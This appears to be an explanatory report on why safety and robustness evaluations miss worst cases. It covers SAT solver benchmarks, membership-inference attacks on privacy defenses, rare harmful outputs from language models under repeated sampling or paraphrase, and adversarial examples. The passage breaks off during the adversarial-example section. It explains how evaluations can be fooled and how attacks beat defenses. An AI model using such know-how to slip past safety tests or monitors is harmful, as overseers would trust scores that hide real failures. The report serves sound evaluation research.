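# When safety tests miss the cases a method cannot handle

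## What it means for a test to sit in a method's easy regime

AI developers apply safety and robustness methods to their systems. A jailbreak defense is meant to stop a chatbot from answering requests that its developer wants it to refuse. A neural-network verifier is a program for proving that a network's answer will stay the same when its input changes slightly. Privacy defenses are meant to keep a model from revealing the records it was trained on, and interpretability tools help researchers find behavior that doesn't show in a model's ordinary answers. In this report, *method* means any such tool whose quality somebody tests. Researchers publish the scores, and other people use them to decide what to trust.

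An *evaluation suite* is the fixed collection of test cases, attacks and scoring rules used to judge a method. Its *test distribution* is how often each kind of case appears in it, if at all. Most published scores measure average-case performance, which is the method's average over the cases in the suite, so they depend on this distribution. Worst-case performance is how the method does on the inputs that suit it least, however rare they are. A method that scores 98% on average can still fail disastrously on those inputs.

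Some of a method's failures come from bugs that a programmer can remove, while others follow from its design. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests by matching them against a list of English phrases will fail on requests in Welsh, and anyone who has read its description can predict this without running a test. A method's *structural worst case* is the set of inputs on which it fails, or takes too long to be useful, because of how it works. For this filter, that set includes requests in Welsh. The *hard region* contains the structural worst case and the cases near it, such as requests that mix English and Welsh. The *easy regime* is the region in which the method succeeds for reasons that do not carry over to the worst case. The filter does well on English requests because its list contains English phrases, so its success on them is not evidence that it will work on Welsh ones.

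Nearly every method has an easy regime, and testing there is not by itself a mistake. A test sits in a method's easy regime, in the sense that makes its score misleading, when three conditions hold together:

1. The method has a structural worst case.
2. The suite gives the hard region little or no weight.
3. The reported claim covers the hard region anyway.

Suppose a share *w* of the suite's cases comes from the hard region, and the method fails on all of them but succeeds on a share *s* of the rest. Its score is then (1 − *w*)*s*. If five of 1,000 cases are hard and the method passes all the others, it scores 99.5%, and a reader cannot tell whether the five failures come from the method's design or are unrelated mistakes unless the authors list them. "Little weight" has no sharp cutoff, but the hard region has little weight if failing every case in it would lower the score too little for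 anyone to notice.

Whether a test misleads depends as much on the claim it is used to support as on the weight it gives to easy and hard cases. If the filter's makers report that it blocks 98% of dangerous requests in English, the claim is true, and readers can see that it doesn't cover Welsh. If they leave out "in English", they are using the same results to support a false claim.

### Random 3-SAT

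The clearest example is random 3-SAT, a family of logic problems that researchers have since turned into tests for neural-network verifiers. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses. Each clause states a value for each of three true-or-false variables and is satisfied if at least one variable has its stated value. Solving the problem means determining whether any assignment of values satisfies every clause.

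Hayes (1997), in *Can't Get No Satisfaction*, gives a toy version with two variables per clause. A prince wants an embassy to invite Peru or exclude Qatar, a queen wants Qatar or Romania or both, and a king wants to snub Romania or Peru or both. Two of the eight possible guest lists please everybody: Peru with Qatar, or Romania alone. Checking every list is easy with three countries, but *n* variables give 2<sup>n</sup> lists, and by 40 or 50 variables the search is impractical.

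Solvers usually do better by backtracking. The standard procedure, which dates to Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam in 1960, guesses a value for one variable, deletes every clause that value satisfies, and removes the variable from the other clauses. If a clause has only one variable left, the solver immediately sets that variable to satisfy it. If a clause has no variables left, some guess was wrong, so the solver returns to the latest guess and tries the other value.

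3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems. No known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the number of variables, and many results in computer science also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the worst formulas need exponential time. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm that refutes this hypothesis, with a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same week. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* then showed that OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every input below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer can store an input large enough to make the algorithm do anything else.

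The new theorem changes less for testing than one might expect, because a structural worst case is a property of a method, not of a problem. Backtracking solvers have such worst cases regardless of what other algorithms exist. To establish that a problem has no solution, most of these solvers need a search at least as long as the shortest proof of that fact in resolution, a simple proof system. *Randomness and Structure* (Gomes and Walsh, 2006) describes classes of random problems for which that proof is almost surely exponentially long.

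Still, many formulas are easy for these solvers. A random 3-SAT formula has *m* clauses over *n* variables, and each clause contains three different variables picked at random, each negated with probability one half. Whether such a formula has a solution, and how hard it is to solve, depends mostly on the ratio *m*/*n*. Hayes reports that with 50 variables, nearly every formula has a solution at 200 clauses, but very few do at 250. The effort needed to solve a formula is low when there are few clauses, rises steeply to a peak around the point where half the formulas have solutions, and then falls again.

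When there are few clauses, solutions are plentiful, and the solver often finds one with hardly any backtracking. When there are many, the solver hits a contradiction after a few guesses and can rule out vast numbers of assignments at once. Near the peak in difficulty, the solver can fill in most of an assignment before it hits a contradiction, so it prunes little and late. Speed at the two easy ends shows that a solver can exploit plentiful solutions and early contradictions, which problems near the peak lack.

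Larrabee and Tsuji (1992), in *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas*, timed solvers on formulas with up to 170 variables. One solver needed less than 10 seconds at the lowest and highest ratios of clauses to variables, but almost 45 minutes at the peak, near 4.3 clauses per variable. At the peak, its average time doubled with every ten additional variables. This solver came from a circuit-testing system and works quite differently from the Davis-Putnam procedure, but solving time peaked at the same ratio for both. Gomes and Walsh report the same peak for a wide range of methods, including local search, which starts from a complete guess and keeps adjusting it.

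In experiments, random formulas switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about 4.26 clauses per variable, but the ratio that required the most computation in Larrabee and Tsuji's small formulas varied between 4.2 and 4.5.

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, used this pattern to explain why other researchers had found random formulas surprisingly easy to solve. AI researchers disagreed at the time about how much NP-hardness mattered in practice, and the easy results were welcome to those who hoped it mattered little.

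The constant-probability model, an older way of generating test formulas, puts each variable or its negation into each clause with a fixed probability *p*, so clauses vary in length. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, explain why this tends to produce easy problems. If *p* is small, some clauses are empty or contain a single variable, which typically makes the formula easy to refute. If *p* is large enough to prevent that, clauses are long and easy to satisfy. Either way, the solver finishes quickly for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Mitchell and colleagues instead fixed the clause length and varied the ratio of clauses to variables. They showed that the right ratio yields hard formulas, which they offered as a benchmark, and that the earlier formulas were easy because of how they were generated.

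The episode meets two of the three conditions, since backtracking solvers have a structural worst case and the older recipe seldom produced formulas near it. Whether it meets the third, about the claim, is less clear-cut. A paper reporting that a solver dealt quickly with constant-probability formulas made no error. The mistake is to conclude from this that "satisfiability testing is easy", and it may well be a reader, not the author, who draws that conclusion.

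A scoring rule can hide a method's failures just as a choice of easy cases can. GSAT is a local-search solver that starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips the variable that most increases the number of satisfied clauses. In *An Empirical Analysis of Search in GSAT*, Gent and Walsh tracked the share of clauses it satisfied during the search. A random assignment satisfies seven clauses in eight, and at 4.3 clauses per variable, where around half of the formulas have no solution, the average leveled off at about 99.3%. Gent and Walsh were trying to understand the search, not grade it. But if somebody had used this figure as a grade, the hardest formulas would have looked nearly as easy as the others, because a formula with one violated clause scores 99.9% even though it is unsolved.

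### Similar faults with different cures

Test-set leakage means that the method, or the people who tuned it, had already seen the test cases. Fresh cases from the same distribution reveal leakage by lowering the score, but they don't lower a score that comes from the easy regime. The solver's typical time would hardly change on a million new formulas with two clauses per variable.

A benchmark is saturated when all the best methods score near the top, so it can no longer rank them. This can happen because the methods improved, including on hard cases. A suite can also sit in the easy regime while its scores are still spread out. Two solvers may differ tenfold in speed on formulas with few clauses per variable, but nobody could predict from this which of them will cope at 4.3 clauses per variable. The usual response to saturation is to make the cases bigger, which may leave them in the easy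 regime. A formula with ten thousand variables and twenty thousand clauses is enormous but still has only two clauses per variable.

Ordinary distribution shift is more closely related. The cases a method meets in use differ from those in the test suite, and its performance changes. Kambhampati and Liu (2013), in *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems*, studied this kind of change by making SAT formulas more realistic. They wrote their own solver and ran it on 100 formulas at each step of 0.1 in the ratio of clauses to variables. In some formulas, variables that had already appeared were more likely to appear again; in others, clauses drew most of their variables from a single cluster. Both features are common in real problems, and both made formulas become hard at a lower ratio than uniformly random formulas do. Results from one homemade solver cannot establish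 how large this shift is in general. But its direction means that someone who used uniform formulas to learn which ratios are safe could be wrong about more realistic ones.

That person has applied a correct finding about one population to another. The easy regime requires a weakness that follows from how the method works. It does not require a second population, since the failing cases may belong to the population that the suite was supposed to sample.

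A suite that draws too few samples from the right population can miss the bad cases by chance. The best example is Gent and Walsh's study of hard problems in easy places. They counted the branches a Davis-Putnam solver had to search on formulas from the constant-probability recipe, excluding empty and single-variable clauses, and on ordinary random 3-SAT. Well below the peak, the typical constant-probability formula with 100 variables needed at most two branches, but a very few needed far more than anything they found at the peak.

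| Formulas (Gent and Walsh) | Variables | Formulas tried per ratio | Most branches at a low, "easy" ratio | Most branches where the median peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-probability | 100 | 1,000 | 9,471 (ratio 2.6) | 623 (ratio 4.0) |
| Constant-probability | 150 | 1,000 | 981,018 (ratio 2.6) | 8,982 (ratio 3.8) |
| Constant-probability, better rule for choosing variables | 250 | 5,000 | 907,614 (ratio 2.6) | 576 (ratio 3.8) |
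| Random 3-SAT, simplified solver | 50 | 100,000 | 98,996 (ratio 2.0) | 1,238 (ratio 4.5) |

In the random 3-SAT experiment, even the 99.99th percentile of difficulty didn't indicate how hard the single worst formula was. If such a formula turns up once in 100,000 draws, a test suite of 1,000 random formulas has about a 1% chance of containing one. So calling the region below the peak easy should mean only that nearly all formulas in it are easy.

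The two faults can overlap. A test suite that gives the bad cases a total weight of one in 100,000 and draws only 1,000 cases has both. Drawing more cases will eventually turn up bad ones unless their weight is zero, in which case the suite has to draw from a different distribution.

### Three thought experiments

Suppose a firm's scheduling software only produces formulas with about two clauses per variable. Its SAT solver does very well on a test suite of such formulas, and the results predict well how the solver will perform for the firm. A vendor who promised speed on loosely constrained formulas would have made an accurate claim, but one who advertised a fast SAT solver would have overclaimed, even though this firm will probably never suffer for it. The fault seems to be that the vendor claimed more than the score supports, while the damage depends on who relies on the claim.

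A firm's claim that it only ever meets easy inputs is empirical, and somebody has to check it. Larrabee and Tsuji tried four very large formulas from circuit testing, with about 2,500 variables and 8,000 clauses. Two of them took their solver about a minute, and the other two were still running after a weekend. About half the clauses had two variables, and shorter clauses are more restrictive, so the ratio of 3.2 clauses per variable can't be compared with the random 3-SAT curve. A busy engineer could easily have made that comparison and placed the formulas on the easy side. The firm's claim also stops being reliable once an attacker chooses the inputs. How much worst cases should count in practice is a larger dispute.

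A method's worst case may exist without anyone being able to find it. The hardest formula that Gent and Walsh met comes close to this. It had 100 variables, and a simplified solver took about a week to find a solution because it made one wrong guess at the start and had to search through the consequences. It searched 350,163,776 branches, more than it needed for a thousand 100-variable formulas from the hard region of random 3-SAT combined. Gent and Walsh looked for a visible feature that set the formula apart, such as its clause lengths, and found none. When they shuffled the formula by renaming variables and reordering clauses, the solver found a solution on the first branch for more than half of the copies.

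A suite builder who cannot recognize the inputs a method fails on can hardly include them on purpose, and deserves no blame for leaving them out. But if the claim about the method is universal, the test still meets the conditions for being in the easy regime, so the claim has to be narrowed. Exempting undiscoverable failures from the definition would be a mistake, because "nobody can find it" describes only who has looked so far, how hard they looked, and whether they knew the design.

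The remaining case is a suite that is easy for method A and hard for method B. Larrabee and Tsuji ran a very similar comparison with two versions of one solver. Version A chose its next variable by a scoring scheme, while version B preferred variables that would split the formula into independent parts. A was about twice as fast on random formulas, but on formulas from a problem about covering a graph with cycles, B was 1.5 times as fast at 40 variables and 40 times as fast at 84.

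Which of two solvers ranks higher can depend on the mix of formulas in the test suite. Suppose solver A takes 1 second on a random formula and 40 seconds on a structured one, while solver B takes 2 seconds on a random formula and 1 second on a structured one. (The round numbers are invented, but the ratios match the ones above.) If a share *x* of the suite is structured, A averages 1 + 39*x* seconds and B averages 2 − *x*, so they tie when *x* is one in 40. In a suite of 200 formulas, A wins if four are structured and B wins if six are. Whoever chose the mix therefore also determined the ranking, quite possibly without noticing. A suite is "easy" or "hard" only in relation to a particular method, and a benchmark that is hard for last year's methods may be easy for this year's.

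The same dispute has arisen again over neural networks. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often report that graph neural networks, which operate on data structured as linked nodes, are superior to classical solvers. They also observe that the field has no standard tests on hard instances. They used statistical physics to construct such tests from random problems, and the classical algorithms still outperformed the graph neural networks on them.

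### Accident and selection

None of the three conditions depends on motive, so a suite can end up in the easy regime without anyone intending it. This can happen when researchers inherit their generators. Gomes and Walsh describe four recipes for random constraint problems, a broader family than SAT in which variables may take more than two values. Researchers used these recipes because they were standard, not because they wanted easy problems. Theorists then proved that, over a wide range of settings, large enough problems almost surely contain a variable whose every value clashes with some other variable, so a simple consistency check can show that the whole problem is unsolvable. Researchers repaired the recipes, but later work showed that a somewhat stronger check could still defeat the repaired versions. Gomes and Walsh add that the original flaw was unlikely to appear at the sizes people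 used, so it may have done little harm.

Computing power also limits what tests can show. Gent and Walsh suspected that rare, extremely hard formulas dominate the average difficulty of large random 3-SAT problems. They could not check this because they had already needed 100,000 formulas at each ratio of clauses to variables to see the effect with 50 variables.

The least visible way for a test suite to end up in a method's easy regime is through the tools used to prepare it. A local-search solver such as GSAT can find a solution but can never prove that there is none, so a fair test needs formulas that are known to have one. The standard procedure was to generate random formulas and use a complete solver, which can also prove that no solution exists, to remove those without one. *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, by Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues, points out that a suite made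 this way leaves out formulas too hard for complete solvers, which are the ones where local search would be most useful. The obvious alternative is to pick a solution in advance and reject every clause that violates it. Gomes and Walsh report that this produces formulas with many solutions, which are much easier for local search than ordinary formulas of the same size.

Time limits can distort results in a similar way. Larrabee and Tsuji tested four circuit formulas on which the original system had timed out. If they had averaged over only the finished runs, they would have left out the two formulas that were still unsolved after a weekend, and the solver's results would have looked better because of those failures.

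Selection is deliberate when an author who has seen the method fail on certain cases, or has good reason to expect it to, leaves those cases out and still makes the broad claim. To show this, a critic needs evidence from outside the suite, such as unpublished earlier runs. A table of solving times at ratios from 1 to 3 might come from someone who copied the range from an older paper, or from someone who saw the times at 4 and left them out. The score supports the same conclusions in both cases, but the fixes differ. A better generator and a list of dropped cases will usually correct an accidental omission, while deliberate selection requires someone other than the author to choose the tests.

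## Averages that hide the most exposed cases: privacy defenses

In a *membership inference* attack, someone who has a record and access to a model guesses whether the record was in the model's training data. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who can show that a record was in the training data learns that the person was a patient there. The attack can work because models usually fit their training records more closely than other records. Researchers judge most privacy defenses by how well they resist this attack.

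The attack gives each record a score and guesses "member" if the score exceeds a threshold. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of training records it correctly calls members, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of other records it wrongly calls members. Guessing "member" at random for 0.1% of all records gives 0.1% on both. Early evaluations reported accuracy over all guesses. But *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that average leakage can be low even when an attacker can reconstruct a few people's data with high confidence. Many researchers therefore now report the TPR at a low FPR, often 0.1%, to measure the share of members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging almost no other records.

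An attack's true positive rate (TPR) is an average when evaluators compute it over a whole dataset. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that at any fixed threshold, the pooled TPR equals the mean of the individual records' TPRs. A record's TPR is the chance that the attack identifies it, measured over many training runs that include it. A pooled TPR of 4% could therefore mean that every member runs a 4% risk, or that the attack always identifies one member in 25 and never identifies the rest.

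### Name and shame

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates the extreme case with a deliberately absurd defense called "name and shame". Its designer picks one target record in advance. The "model" outputs only a 1 if that record was in the training data or a 0 if it wasn't, so it completely exposes one person while perfectly protecting everyone else.

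Suppose evaluators take a dataset D, train on a random half of it, and let the attacker guess about every record. Aerni and colleagues show that a pooled evaluation then gives

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|,

where |D| counts members and non-members together. To see where the last term comes from, consider an attacker who accuses only the target, and only when the model outputs 1. This attacker never makes a false accusation. The target is a member in half of the random splits, and identifying it then catches one of |D|/2 members, so the average TPR is 1/|D|. On all other records the attacker can do no better than chance.

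At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate is at most 0.2% for a dataset of 1,000 records, which is twice what random guessing achieves. The limit falls to 0.102% with 50,000 records and 0.1001% with a million, even though the defense is the same and an attacker can identify the target every time.

Name and shame meets all three conditions for a test in the easy regime. The target is the structural worst case, the suite gives it a weight of only one in |D|, and a claim that the defense protects the training data applies to the target too. A larger test is more misleading, because each safe record the evaluators add reduces the target's weight.

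### Exposure in real data

Nobody would deploy name and shame, so it matters how unevenly ordinary models expose their records. Aerni and colleagues examined 20,000 undefended image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They used the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), in which the attacker first trains "shadow" models with and without the target image. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from shadow models trained on the image and another to the scores from the rest, then checks which curve better explains the score from the model under attack. They used 64 of the classifiers as shadow models and attacked the other 19,936.

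The attack had a TPR of about 4% at 0.1% FPR across the whole dataset. When Aerni and colleagues computed the rates separately for each image, with a threshold that kept that image's FPR at 0.1%, the TPR for the most exposed image was 99.9%. The most exposed images included people labeled "truck", a boat on land and an airplane without wings. Thousands of ordinary truck pictures don't help a model learn to label these people "truck", so it has to memorize the image.

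The exact figures depend on some debatable choices. Jälkö and colleagues found that using a single threshold for all records produces very uneven false positive rates, which made pooled evaluations overstate average exposure in their experiments. Correcting for this would probably widen the gap between 4% and 99.9%. But they also show that drawing every training set from the same fixed pool makes the models too similar, so members look easier to detect than they are. When each training set uses half the pool, as it did here, the estimated variance may be half the true value. If the two bell curves are equally wide, fully correcting for this would lower 99.9% to about 90%, which would still leave the person in the picture highly exposed.

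Averaging over many possible datasets can also hide risk, because a record's exposure depends on the other records in the dataset. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) reports that this kind of evaluation wrongly classifies a substantial number of records as low risk.

### Why 500 canaries can replace 20,000 models

Few researchers can train 20,000 models per defense. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% for a single record takes so many because that rate means one false alarm per thousand guesses about non-members, and each model yields only one guess about the record. With 64 models, the record is absent from the training data of 32, so the smallest measurable FPR above zero is about 3%. With 19,936 victim models, the record is absent from the training data of about 10,000, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to about ten false alarms.

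Aerni and colleagues got comparable precision from 64 models by using 500 *canaries*, which are test records inserted because the testers expect them to be among the most exposed. They put each canary into the training data of a random half of the models. That gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms.

This again pools results across canaries, which is safe only if they are all about as exposed as the worst real record. Five hundred random images would give roughly the same 4% as the full dataset. The 500 most exposed images give 63%, because exposure drops so steeply that most of them are much safer than the worst one. Random images with random wrong labels worked as canaries, and their results closely matched those for the single most exposed image.

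Canaries also have to be independent of one another. If all 500 were pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and none of them would stand out. Random wrong labels avoid this because they contain no pattern to learn. Later work, such as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), reuses the setup of 500 canaries and 64 models. Auditors who train only one model to save even more computation get weaker estimates, which several groups attribute to canaries interfering with one another, according to *Detectability without Interference* (2026).

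### Five defenses retested

Aerni and colleagues then applied their approach to five defenses. They tuned the privacy settings of those that had any, and kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images at 88% or more for all five.

- HAMP randomizes a model's confidence scores but preserves the order of its guesses.
- RelaxLoss stops training from fitting the data too closely.
- SELENA trains 25 "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns to imitate, for each record, only teachers that never saw that record.
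- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains its final model entirely on synthetic images.
- Self-supervised learning (SSL) learns from images without labels and uses the labels only in a small last step. Its inventors did not design it to stop membership inference, but researchers have studied its privacy. The table covers two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

The baseline for comparison is DP-SGD, a training procedure that limits how much one record can influence each training step and adds random noise. With enough noise, it provides *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that limits membership inference against every record, including the most exposed one. A smaller value of the parameter ε means a stronger guarantee.

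| Method | Pooled TPR, standard attack | TPR on canaries, strongest attack tried | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
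| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| No defense | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

All TPRs are at 0.1% FPR. Both the TPRs and the ranking of the defenses change between the pooled column and the canaries. DFKD looks like the best of the five defenses in the pooled column but is second worst on canaries. Some earlier papers had argued that such methods are private because the synthetic images don't look like the training images.

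For RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, both columns come from the standard attack, so the whole increase is due to which records the evaluators scored. The other two also needed an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defense. LiRA relies on confidence scores, which HAMP scrambles, so Aerni and colleagues instead queried the model on 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image and recorded which ones it classified correctly. Compared with LiRA, this nearly tripled the pooled TPR and raised the TPR on canaries by more than ten percentage points.

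For MoCo, adapting the attack to directly examine the part of the model that learns without labels raised the pooled TPR from 2.0% to 23.6%. The canaries then raised it to 65.0%, a smaller proportional increase. An attacker who could see only the model's final outputs reached 3.6% in the pooled test.

SELENA is the best example of a worst case that follows from a method's design. Its designers proved that the teachers leak nothing about a record if the attacker queries them only on that record. But the final model is trained on the teachers' outputs for *all* the records. Suppose a mislabeled image has a near-duplicate in the training data. For the duplicate, the final model learns to match teachers that weren't trained on the duplicate. Some of those teachers were trained on the mislabeled image, so they pass on its wrong label. Aerni and colleagues measured a TPR of 13.8% with mislabeled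 canaries alone and 52.7% with duplicates added. The duplicate was present only half the time, and when they put it in every training set, the TPR reached 99.7%. SELENA's designers had conjectured that such records were unlikely to exist in practice, but CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates with conflicting labels, such as a bird that closely resembles another bird labeled "airplane".

DP-SGD did surprisingly well, given that Aerni and colleagues used so little noise that its privacy guarantee was worthless. Differential privacy limits the ratio of TPR to FPR to roughly e<sup>ε</sup>, and ε was about 3,558 in the medium version and 180 million in the high-accuracy one. Even so, HAMP exposed its canaries ten times as often as the medium version, at about the same accuracy. DP-SGD lost this advantage at the highest accuracy levels, where SELENA was more accurate than the high-accuracy version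 and leaked less, though an attacker could identify over half the canaries for either.

These results come from a single dataset, CIFAR-10. They also depend on how well the researchers guessed which canaries to insert, since nobody has a systematic way to find the best ones for a given defense, and a better attack could raise any of the figures. Canaries can also be more exposed than any real record. This is a particular concern for SSL, where the canaries came from ImageNet, so the 65.0% figure does not measure the exposure of any actual CIFAR-10 image. It is less of a concern for the defenses tested with mislabeled canaries, because mislabeled images were among the most exposed in CIFAR-10 itself.

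### Failures too rare to turn up

Canaries help when testers can guess which cases are worst. Otherwise, testers must rely on a random sample to include those cases. If a system fails on a share *p* of its uses, *n* random tests will all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 500, this is about 61%, so most testers would report a perfect score. Over a million uses, the same system would fail about 1,000 times. This estimate assumes that uses are independent and conditions stay fixed, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes, so it doesn't apply to users who keep adjusting their requests until one works.

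A perfect score limits how large the failure rate *p* can be. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. It takes 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. By the same formula, 500 tests without a failure show only that the rate is below about 0.6%, which allows up to about 6,000 failures in a million uses. These limits hold only if the tests are independent draws from real use.

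Testers may also care about failures of a kind they have never seen, since they can often fix the kinds they know. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) compute an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. Testers can check this limit after every session and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. In a simulation based on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 kinds, the limit fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average. Even after that much testing, the guarantee still allows a new kind of failure in almost one session in ten. The guarantee also requires test tasks that match those in deployment, or that differ from them in a known way.

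A language model can refuse a request one time and give a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Another language model judged the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The 74.0% is therefore less certain than it looks, but the difference between one answer and thousands is surely real.

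Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, then reduced each answer's weight in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to give it. This method, *importance sampling*, let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's weights. It is also less dependable when searching for rare inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest behaviors, such a search often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero.

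### Extrapolating from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. Every request has some probability of producing the bad behavior, even if it produced a harmless answer in the test. They measure this probability for each test request, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to larger numbers of requests.

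Suppose (with invented numbers) that one request in 100 has at least a 10<sup>−6</sup> chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10<sup>−3.6</sup> chance. Looking at requests ten times rarer multiplies the exponent by 0.6. The forecast assumes that this pattern continues, so one request in 10,000 should reach 10<sup>−2.2</sup>, or about 0.7%, and one in 100,000 should reach about 5%. A developer who saw only harmless answers to 1,000 requests could therefore learn that a harmful answer is likely among 100,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this pattern, but only far enough into the tail.

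Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 requests to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. Their forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, in place of the probability of harmful answers in general.

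The forecasts assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while popular models receive billions of requests. Small changes in wording can also change the estimated risk. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase their harmful requests, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer one of the requests harmfully rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

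Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two ways the forecast can go wrong. The trend may bend beyond the range of the test, or the test may lack a rare kind of request that turns up in deployment. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates only 34% of the time, but one model generated all their requests for each substance from a single prompt, so those requests were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

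A better forecasting formula can't solve the second problem. If a model's behavior on common requests carries little information about its behavior on rare ones, no forecast based only on common requests can work.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the models so that their worst failures would follow the trend, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The training needs a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one experiment, a model was supposed to keep a password secret. Training it without the safeguard improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The training also used large sets of examples that included the rare kinds of input, so it offers no protection against kinds nobody has thought to collect.

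## Attacks that were not designed for the defense: adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. An *adversarial example* is a picture that somebody has altered so slightly that people still see, say, a cat, but the classifier labels it "dog". Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the number of papers on the problem at more than 3,000, and many of them proposed defenses.

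The *perturbation budget* is the largest change an attacker may make to a picture. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures from the privacy tests, the budget is usually 8/255, so each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may move up or down by at most about 0.03. A defense's *robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every change within the budget.

Evaluators cannot try every alteration of a picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so even if each could only go up, go down or stay the same, there would be 3<sup>3072</sup> versions to check. Evaluators instead run an attack, which searches for an alteration that causes an error, and they count the picture as robust if the search finds none. The share of pictures counted as robust is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search might find errors that this one missed.

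In the privacy tests, safe records diluted the exposed ones. In tests with adversarial examples, the failures can be missing altogether, because the attack determines which altered pictures get tested. The attack is therefore part of the test distribution. If a weak attack only produces altered pictures that the defense labels correctly, the ones the defense would mislabel have a weight of zero, and adding more test pictures doesn't help. The condition about the claim is also easy to meet, since robust accuracy is by definition a claim about every permitted alteration.

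Most attacks are *gradient-based*. They use a *loss*, a number that is low when the classifier is confident in the right label and rises as it becomes less so. The gradient is the slope of the loss in each direction, so it shows for every color value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

x<sub>k+1</sub> = Proj(x<sub>k</sub> + α · sign(∇L(x<sub>k</sub>))),

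where x<sub>k</sub> is the current picture, L is the loss and α is the step size. Each color value moves by α in the direction that increases the loss, and "Proj" pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge.

### How a gradient search can miss every error

A simple example is a classifier that takes a single number as input and chooses between two labels. The input is 0.50, its correct label is "cat", and the attacker may move it anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. The classifier makes a mistake when its probability for "cat" drops below one half. As a defense, its designer rounds every input to the nearest 0.05 before classifying it.

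| Input | Probability of "cat", no defense | Probability of "cat", with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

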